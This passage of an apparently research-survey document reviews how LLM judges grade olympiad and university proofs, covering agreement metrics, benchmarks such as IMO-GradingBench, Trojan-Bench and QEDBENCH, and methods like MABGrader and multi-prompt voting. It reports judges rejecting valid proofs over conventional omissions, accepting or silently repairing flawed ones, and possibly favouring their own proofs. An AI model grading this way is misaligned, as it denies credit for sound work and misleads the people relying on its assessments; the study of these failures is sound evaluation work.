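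Mahdavi and colleagues found that judging each proof repeatedly improved the choice of proof, but only up to about 32 judgments per proof. To save computation, they first ran a knockout tournament in which a model compared proofs in pairs. The tournament reduced 256 proofs to 16, and the model then judged each of those 32 times. This takes 752 calls instead of the 8,192 needed to judge every proof 32 times. On USAMO 2025 Problem 2, this method picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler baseline never did. Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader instead uses extra calls to have a model argue for each possible mark before choosing one.

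Repeated judging is most useful when a system also revises its proofs. Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs per problem and had the model analyze each one 64 times. The model then used the reported errors to rewrite the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts confirmed that the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the Putnam 2024.

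Grading a proof several times can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. When Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 incorrect proofs for two hard USAMO problems, it marked seven as correct. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgments nor giving it a reference solution fixed this.

NVIDIA's system for IMO 2026 had a milder version of this problem. During the search, Moshkov and colleagues accepted a proof only if two trained models, judging it eight times each, gave it full marks every time. They then used 48 more judgments per proof, on the 0–7 scale, to choose which one to submit. The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold cutoff, while its own judges had estimated about 32. The overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate panel of models that graded the proofs after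 the contest also estimated about 32 and erred on the same two problems.

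## How closely do LLM judges agree with human experts?

How reliable a judge looks depends a lot on how researchers count its mistakes. Suppose that experts have graded 100 proofs and found 30 of them correct, and that a judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 correct proofs | 27 | 3 |
| 70 wrong proofs | 14 | 56 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 83 of the 100 proofs (27 + 56). But a judge that marked every proof as failing without reading it would agree on 70.

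Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach if they handed out the same numbers of passes and fails at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here the experts pass 30% of the proofs and the judge passes 41%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.30 × 0.41 = 12.3% of the proofs and both would fail 0.70 × 0.59 = 41.3%. The expected chance agreement is therefore $p_e=0.536$, which gives $\kappa\approx 0.63$. The judge that fails everything has a kappa of 0.

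Another remedy is to give correct and wrong proofs equal weight, however many there are of each. The judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, and the average of these rates, 85%, is its balanced accuracy. Balanced F1 combines the same two rates, $a$ and $b$, as $2ab/(a+b)$, which is 84.7% for this judge and is low if either rate is low. A judge that accepted every correct proof but rejected only 20% of the wrong ones would have a balanced accuracy of 60% and a balanced F1 of 33%.

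Only 27 of the 41 proofs the judge passed are correct, so about a third of the problems a benchmark would count as solved are false acceptances. This share depends on the solver as well as the judge. The same judge would pass 9 correct proofs and 18 wrong ones from a weaker solver that gets 10 proofs in 100 right, and 54 correct proofs and 8 wrong ones from a solver that gets 60 right. The agreement rates would be similar, at 81% and 86%, but false acceptances would fall from two-thirds of the passes to about one-eighth.

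For scores from 0 to 7, the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which earlier served to compare two human experts. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of proofs to which the expert gives $i$ and the judge gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Weighted kappa is stricter than correlation. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and a judge gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, because the judge ranks and spaces the proofs correctly. But every score is 4 points too high, so every squared gap is 16. Randomly shuffling the scores would give an average squared gap of 18.5, so $\kappa_w=1-16/18.5\approx 0.14$. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern on one set of proofs that Ospanov and colleagues generated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the target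 scores but a weighted kappa of only 0.12, because they were 3.4 points too high on average.

### Average scores are easier to match than single scores

Luong and colleagues report that scores from their LLM judge, ProofAutoGrader, correlate with human experts' scores at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These correlations are between average scores for whole systems, not scores for single proofs. Fourteen systems each wrote proofs for 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. For each set, Luong and colleagues correlated the systems' average scores from the judge with their average scores from the experts.

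Averages are much easier to get right, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that a judge's errors on single proofs are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In an average over 30 proofs, the standard deviation of the error shrinks to $2/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.37$ points. The experts' averages for the 14 systems on the advanced problems are much further apart, with a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. The correlation to expect is therefore about

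$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{1.16^2+0.37^2}}\approx 0.95.$$

So even a judge this erratic could match ProofAutoGrader's correlation of 0.93. Much of that correlation would come from one system, Gemini Deep Think, which scored far above the rest. Without it, the same judge would get about 0.89. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so a judge could also give every proof one point too many without being penalized.

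The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a judge that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake with every system, and those errors don't cancel out. On 170 internal Google DeepMind systems, ProofAutoGrader's correlation with the experts was lower, at 0.87.

High correlations support using a judge to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to compare systems with similar scores. With the errors assumed above, the difference between two systems' average scores would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while the experts' average scores for GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 on the advanced problems were within 2 points of each other. Luong and colleagues recommend combining ProofAutoGrader with human checking when the grades of individual proofs matter.

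IMO-GradingBench tests how well a judge grades individual solutions. It has 1,000 model-written solutions to the 30 advanced problems, all graded by experts. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4–6), partial (1–3) or incorrect (0). The categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

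| Judge | Right category | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |

Even a perfect judge would have an average error of about 0.3 points, because the error calculation counts the four categories as 7, 6, 1 and 0. If a solution deserves a 3, for example, a perfect judge's score is always off by two points.

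Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, although ProofAutoGrader, which is built on it, achieved a correlation of 0.93. Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference, because ProofAutoGrader also gets a reference solution and a marking scheme. Luong and colleagues give both explanations but don't measure how much each contributes.

### Cheap judges on a pass-or-fail test

Grayzel used the same 1,000 solutions for an easier task. The judges received the reference solution but not the marking scheme, and only had to decide whether each solution reached a pass mark of 6. By that standard, 34% of the solutions pass.

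Grayzel compared three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with two leading commercial models on a sample of 200 solutions, mainly to test whether a cheap judge would be good enough. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of the solutions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These four judges had kappas between 0.65 and 0.72. The third open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, was measurably worse, with 79.5% agreement.

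The order of the top four judges means little, because GPT-OSS's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%, and Grayzel ran the commercial models only once. The data do support the conclusion that the two best cheap judges are at most five percentage points worse than the commercial ones, even when Grayzel accounted for the 200 solutions coming from only 30 problems.

Grayzel then ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions and combined their verdicts in two ways.

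| Judge or rule | Agreement | Kappa | Correct proofs passed | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.72 | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.67 | 88.9% | 71.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.60 | 95.3% | 64.0% |
| At least two of three pass | 86.3% | 0.71 | 91.2% | 74.4% |
| All three pass | 87.9% | 0.73 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Fail everything | 65.9% | 0 | 0% | – |

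The two voting rules have agreement rates within noise of each other, but they make different mistakes. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof leaves 45 false acceptances among about 310 passes, or one in seven. A majority vote leaves more than twice as many false acceptances but wrongly rejects far fewer correct proofs. The unanimous rule would usually be the better choice for a benchmark used to announce solved problems.

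Grayzel noticed the strict rule's advantage during the analysis, which made the finding suspect. To test it, Grayzel predicted that the rule would also win on the 600 unused solutions before grading them. The rule only tied with the majority vote on agreement, but the solutions it passed were again more often correct, 86% against 78%. The same was true on Ma and colleagues' ProofBench. However, the ranking of the judges did not carry over. Gemma went from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst, so the judge that does best on one set of proofs may be the wrong choice for the next.

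The commercial models also ranked proofs by quality better than the cheap judges on the sample of 200, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 against 0.62 to 0.68. But the cheap judges reached 0.70 to 0.74 on all 1,000 solutions. Grayzel could not afford to run the commercial models on the full set, so their apparent advantage may be an accident of the sample.

Human graders had given 32 of the 45 falsely accepted proofs a 4 or a 5, so not all of these acceptances were gross errors. The judges' prompt did not allow those scores. The closest scores a judge could give were 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. Only 13 of the 310 passes, about 4%, went to proofs with a human score of 3 or less.

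Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Its explanations often depended on a single question of standards, such as whether a solver can cite a classical theorem without proving it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a complete proof, which a stronger model can't settle on its own.

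### Planted errors

A pass-or-fail test on ordinary model-written proofs contains many easy cases, which Ospanov and colleagues designed Trojan-Bench to exclude. For each of its 48 solutions, they chose a target score at random, then took a correct proof and put errors in the steps worth the points to be deducted. They list 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. An error in a basic step also loses points in the later steps that rely on it.

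They tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Each model graded with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and most also graded without them. The table shows the weighted kappa for some of the models after averaging 16 scores per solution, and how far each model's average score was above or below the experts'.

| Judge | Kappa with documents | Kappa without | Bias with documents | Bias without |
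|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.1 | +0.8 |

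No model reached the experts' 0.76, or even the 0.70 considered acceptable in general education. The top models' scores are too close to rank on 48 solutions, but they are clearly higher than GPT-4o's.

Three models in the table graded worse with the documents than without them. The damaged solutions follow the reference closely and mention the right theorems, so they match the wording of the marking scheme even where the argument fails. Ospanov and colleagues found that the weaker judges went through the scheme line by line and awarded points for this resemblance. Without the scheme, the same judges had to assess the argument as a whole and graded more harshly.

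### MABGrader treats each score as an option to test

Repeated grading does little to correct this kind of error because the scores rarely differ. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 scores agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader instead prompts the model to generate arguments for scores it would not otherwise have given.

The method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", and has to find the one that pays best without wasting too many plays on the others. Here the arms are the eight scores from 0 to 7. The model first writes the best case it can for each score. The same model then rates how fair one of these arguments is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a reward between 0 and 1. After rating each argument once, the program chooses the next score to test by

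$$g_t=\arg\max_{g\in\{0,\dots,7\}}\left[\hat\mu_g(t)+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g(t)}}\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_g(t)$ is the average reward of score $g$ so far, and $N_g(t)$ is the number of times the model has rated it before round $t$. The second term is a bonus for scores with few ratings, and $c$, which Ospanov and colleagues set to 0.25, controls its size.

Suppose that after the first eight ratings, the argument for 5 points has a reward of 1 and the argument for 7 points has 0.75. All the bonuses are equal, so round 9 rates the argument for 5 again. If that rating is 0.5, the average for 5 drops to 0.75, level with 7. But the bonus for 5 is now 0.38, against 0.54 for 7, so round 10 rates the argument for 7. The process stops after 16 ratings, which together with the eight opening arguments makes 24 model calls per solution.

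Ospanov and colleagues compared MABGrader with a vote over 16 scores that used ProofGrader's prompt. Both methods had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Model | Vote over 16 scores | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

MABGrader's headline gain of 26.4% in weighted kappa matches the average of the four judges' relative gains, but the strongest judge didn't improve. MABGrader also didn't produce the best score on this test, since the plain average of 16 DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores reached 0.69. The method brings overgenerous judges closer to the level of the best one.

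Part of the effect comes from MABGrader's tie rule, which chooses the lowest score when several tie for the highest reward. Experts gave one solution to Problem 5 a score of 5 points, but Gemini 3 Pro had dismissed an indexing error in it as a typo and given it 7 points in all 16 attempts. MABGrader got full rewards both for an argument that treated the error as a typo and for one that treated it as a serious gap, so the tie rule picked the 5. This rule pushes scores down, which helps a generous judge but could hurt a strict one. Qwen3.5-27B's scores went from nearly 2 points too high to 1 point too low.

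Most of MABGrader's improvement comes from making the model write an argument for each score. The bandit formula adds little accuracy. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every argument five times gave a weighted kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full method. The formula reduces the number of ratings needed for that level of agreement from 40 to 16. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it does not help with reference-free grading, where the judges did worst.

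### University-level proofs without a reference

VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench*, tests reference-free grading on harder mathematics. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. They selected for hard cases by keeping proofs that an LLM judge had graded inconsistently over repeated attempts. Experts with doctoral-level training then marked every error in each proof up to the first fatal one.

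One of the proofs tries to show that, among curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It correctly derives that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle. But it never proves that a shortest curve exists, and the experts marked this gap as fatal. They also recorded a harmless mix-up over the direction of a vector, which would have been enough on its own for the proof to be counted as incorrect under the benchmark's rules.

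Kong and colleagues report balanced F1 in two forms. The plain form scores only the verdict. The stricter form also uses a second model to compare the judge's objections with the experts', and a judge that rejects a proof for the wrong reasons gets only partial credit.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
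| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best score with reasons is 65.1. The results on invalid proofs are more alarming. Claude Opus 4.8 passed more than 60% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about half. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, but it wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues judged that in 94 of those cases it had penalized a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

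Models that write proofs well don't necessarily judge them well. Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between a model's proof-writing score and its balanced F1 as a judge on 31 doctoral-exam problems. Better proof writers rejected more invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78, but they also tended to reject more valid ones.

### Why do the results differ so much?

GPT-OSS-120B took part in two of these studies and looks like a different judge in each. It rejected about 82% of the wrong proofs in Grayzel's full test, but only 39% in VerifierBench. Several features of the tests pull in the same direction:

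| Test | Judge receives | Proofs | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench, original test | Problem only | Olympiad, natural errors | None; four categories |
| IMO-GradingBench, Grayzel's test | Reference solution | Olympiad, natural errors | 6 or 7 points |
| Trojan-Bench | With and without reference and scheme | Olympiad, planted errors | None; scores from 0 to 7 |
| VerifierBench | Problem only | University, natural errors, hard cases | No errors, even minor ones |

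The reference solution probably explains much of this. On Trojan-Bench, the best weighted kappa for the same solutions falls from 0.69 to 0.53 when judges grade without the documents. Grayzel also contrasts the strong results of cheap judges with a reference-free study by Naik and colleagues (2026), in which such judges were about 10% less accurate than leading models. Weaker models probably benefit more from a reference, if they don't just match phrases.

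Measured agreement also depends on the pass mark. Most of the proofs that the strict voting rule wrongly accepted were worth 4 or 5 points, so a more lenient pass mark would have made those verdicts correct. VerifierBench uses a stricter standard and counts a judge as wrong if it overlooks a small error that most graders would forgive.

The fraction of a judge's passes that are wrong also depends on how many of the proofs it grades are correct. Kong and colleagues' counts imply that slightly more than half of the proofs in VerifierBench are valid, and that about 23% of the proofs GPT-5.5 passed were not. If its acceptance rates for valid and invalid proofs stayed the same on a set where only 34% were correct, as in Grayzel's test, about 40% of its passes would be wrong, but its balanced F1 would not change. Reporting the two rates separately would let readers work out what they imply for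 a solver of a different strength.

Planted errors make the largest measured difference. Ospanov and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on ProofBench, whose proofs contain solvers' own errors, and it reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 with the documents. On Trojan-Bench, where the errors are planted, it reached 0.36. Many ProofBench proofs are plainly worthless, and a judge gets a high kappa by separating those from the complete ones. Trojan-Bench tests how a judge handles a nearly correct proof, which becomes more relevant as solvers improve and make fewer crude errors.

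The level of the mathematics may affect agreement with experts less than it seems to. On the doctoral-exam part of VerifierBench, balanced F1 with reasons was lower than on the whole set for GPT-5.5 (58.0), higher for Claude Opus 4.8 (63.3) and almost the same for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That part has only 91 proofs, and no study has given the same judges olympiad and university proofs under the same rules.

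Newer judges are not consistently better. GPT-5.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.2 in plain balanced F1, but Claude Opus 4.8 only matched GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash when both had the documents. Evaluators therefore have to test a new judge before relying on it.

None of the four studies includes current leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether a late-2026 model with a good marking scheme would match the experts' 0.76 on planted errors. The newest commercial judges in their main tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and both graded only without a reference. Grayzel left out GPT-5.5 Pro because of its cost.

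## What mistakes do LLM judges make?

Agreement rates show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models misjudged olympiad proofs, then read flawed proofs that the judges had accepted.

Two of the six judges were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were smaller open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. In collections scored from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

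Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. Flawed proofs account for most of the gap. The small models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of them than the commercial models did, while the two groups' rates of false rejection differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false negative", because the judge has missed an error. Many other papers call the same mistake a "false positive".)

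### Copying an error, or quietly fixing it

A common mistake is to repeat a proof's faulty reasoning and approve it. In an example from Naik and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. DeepSeek-R1's reversed bound in the $abc=1$ problem shows how this can happen. A judge that restates that proof line by line sees two true estimates and a familiar-looking subtraction. To catch the error, it has to notice that the minus sign reverses the second estimate.

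The other failure is that the judge fills in a missing argument itself. When GPT-OSS-120B graded a proof that omitted part of a case analysis, it invented the justification and never flagged the gap, so it graded a more complete proof than the one it had received. Naik and colleagues found both failures in all the models.

Models also try to repair proofs that can't be fixed because the statement is false. BrokenArXiv, the MathArena test that asks for proofs of false statements, has a variant in which the model can criticize and revise its proof up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the models mostly tried to fix their flawed proofs when they should have rejected the statement. They were checking their own work, so they might do better at judging proofs they didn't write.

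Some judges make the opposite mistake and reject proofs over legitimate gaps. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a Gemini judge agreed well with human graders overall, but it tended to fail proofs for using an unfamiliar theorem, even correctly, instead of arguing from first principles. Similarly, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections on VerifierBench were for conventional omissions or harmless notation.

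### How much depends on the prompt?

Naik and colleagues tested every judge with three prompts from earlier work. One contains hardly any grading instructions, one describes what each mark from 0 to 7 means, and one requires a strict check of every step. The strict prompt hurt performance most, reducing the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%.

This figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because the paper uses percentages that way elsewhere. For example, it gives 15.9% as its largest gain in consistency. That must be in points, because one of its gains, from 76.8% to 92.0%, is 15.2 points but a relative increase of about 20%, which would exceed the stated maximum.

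Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which it accepts correct proofs and rejects flawed ones, fell by 27.3 points. The prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models. If GPT-5.2 became no worse at rejecting flawed proofs, the share of correct proofs it accepted must have fallen by at least 54.6 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

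Strictness can still be useful. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B a stricter prompt, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct more than doubled. That measure doesn't count correct proofs that the judge rejects, whereas half of the balanced accuracy score is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts.

While grading the USAMO 2026, the MathArena team found that small problems in the wording of marking schemes often misled the LLM judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

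A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Naik and colleagues ran each prompt three times on each proof and counted how often all three verdicts matched, which they call self-consistency. This is a demanding measure. If a judge accepts a certain proof in 80% of its runs, three independent runs will agree only

$$0.8^3+0.2^3=52\%$$

of the time. The small models were up to 25 points less consistent than the commercial ones. Higher reasoning effort made every model more consistent.

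Combining judges also makes the results more consistent. When Grayzel passed a proof only if all three cheap judges passed it, agreement with human graders averaged 90.2% and varied by 0.9 points between runs, less than half as much as for the most variable single judges. Some of the variation may have come from the hosting service, which sent requests to different providers.

Consistency is not accuracy, however. A judge that rejects every proof is perfectly consistent.

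### Twelve calls with eight prompts

Small models may miss errors because of how people prompt them. Naik and colleagues tested whether better prompts help, using 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini used the reference solution and marking guidelines to describe the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote a set of prompts. The goal was that, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the described error.

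The final set of twelve prompts found 137 of the 140 errors. One prompt makes the judge list the premises of each step, which exposed the invalid combination of inequalities. Because judges tend to repair flawed proofs, another prompt asks what changes the proof would need and fails it if there are any. This prompt found the incomplete case analysis. The strictest prompt, which tells the judge to assume the proof is wrong, found only 108 errors by itself.

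Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need. That conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B better than Qwen3.5-35B, which found 90 errors with the same prompts. The test also doesn't count false alarms, and judges using some of these prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. A model also wrote the error descriptions, and people checked only 15 of them.

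A second search produced a more balanced set of eight prompts for actual grading. The judge runs a general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each. One of the specialized prompts compares what the proof shows with what the problem asks, and another checks the conditions of every theorem. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

Under this rule, a proof needs votes from both kinds of prompt to pass. If all five general calls reject it, it gets at most seven votes, and if all seven specialized calls reject it, it gets at most five. Neither is enough. But if only one specialized call detects a fatal error, the proof still passes with eleven votes. Allowing fewer rejections would catch more such errors but would also reject more correct proofs.

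Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B improved from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly more than the stated maximum, and overtook both commercial models. The researchers had tuned the prompts with GPT-OSS-120B on IMO-GradingBench, so this improvement with a different model and a different collection is good evidence that the method generalizes. But even with all twelve calls, GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on IMO-GradingBench.

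Both the variety of the prompts and the number of calls matter. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt. Running the best single prompt twelve times also did worse than the varied set, because its votes tended to be correlated. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) had already divided the work similarly, using one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Their combined verdicts matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

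### University proofs and 48 experts

Judges made far more false acceptances in a test on university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems in ten subjects, taken from textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded so that models could not simply recall a solution. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

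The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with one small oversight, such as a missing edge case, can still score 0.9, while a small but real mistake lowers the score to 0.75. Proofs needed at least 0.9 to pass, and 67.7% did.

Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-acceptance rate but still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, passed 74.8%. Some of these proofs had only one isolated mistake, so not every false acceptance was a gross error.

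DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but only because its errors partly canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and it failed 12.3% of those they had passed. About 21% of its verdicts were therefore wrong.

The judges' errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges marked proofs down for skipping routine steps that specialists leave out, for example when calculating a standard contour integral.

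Random grading errors could explain part of this pattern. Solvers did badly in combinatorics, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only 9.1% of the problems, and very well in complex analysis. A judge that makes random errors will look generous when most proofs are bad, because most of its errors will be passing bad proofs. It will look harsh when most proofs are good, because most of its errors will be failing good ones. The complex-analysis result may also depend on very few problems. A separate check for solutions available online covered 214 of the 272 problems, and only six of those were in complex analysis.

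A judge can read the right part of a proof and still misjudge it. One problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane without crossings. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing. Its own regions match the original graph's vertices one for one only if the original graph is connected. For example, two separate points with no edges leave a single region, so their dual is a single point, which has one region instead of two. The experts gave 0.5 to proofs that never assumed the graph was connected. A Claude judge gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its construction as sound.

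In the other case, the judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, found the error and gave the proof 0.5. The task was to construct a function $g$ for which the integral of $|g|^p$ is finite but the integral of $|g|^q$ is infinite for every $q\neq p$, and the proposed function fails for every $q<p$. Gonzalez and colleagues call the score highly lenient. But the judge credited the proof with establishing part of the result, and experts could disagree about how much that part is worth.

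The scoring format may have contributed to such errors. Each judge had to give a bare number before explaining it, so any reasoning that shaped the score was hidden. However, in additional runs that let judges write their analysis first, they often identified serious flaws and still gave generous scores. Asking for a simple pass or fail did not remove the leniency either.

### A stricter marking scheme barely changed the grades

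Gonzalez and colleagues also had the judges use a second, stricter marking scheme for each problem. It penalized proofs that used advanced theorems a student on the course would have to derive. The table shows the results under this scheme.

| Judge | Failed proofs that the judge passed | Passed proofs that the judge failed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
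| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |
| Pass everything | 100% | 0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell by less than four points and Llama 4 Maverick's by less than three. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a judge's built-in standard for a good proof outweighs its instructions.

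The correlation is weak evidence for that claim, because the experts had graded only under the more permissive scheme. A judge that followed the new rules perfectly would have agreed with the experts less. The small changes in pass rates are better evidence, but interpreting them requires knowing how many proofs used a forbidden theorem, which the paper does not report. The result is compatible with the large prompt effects that Naik and colleagues found, because a ban on certain theorems affects only the proofs that use them, while an instruction to doubt every step affects every proof.

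### Do polished proofs get higher marks?

Ma and colleagues found that the proofs o3 scored far too high usually combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. Gonzalez and colleagues later looked for a measurable sign of this by correlating each judge's scores with the proof's LaTeX density, the share of the text made up of symbols, equations and commands. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is indistinguishable from zero.

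These effects are small. Even for Qwen 2.5 Max, LaTeX density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. A fair judge could also show this correlation if better proofs contain more formulas. That explanation is less likely because GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores tracked the experts' most closely, showed no such link. Still, a direct test would give judges the same argument in plain and elaborate versions.

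The MathArena team tried to remove differences in style before grading proofs for the USAMO 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof in a standard format, and the team checked that the model followed the formatting instructions reliably. They did not report how the grades would have changed without this step.

### Do judges favor their own proofs?

The same USAMO results seem at first to show clear self-preference. They include three models' scores after human review and the scores each model would have given as the only judge.

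| Author of the proofs | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

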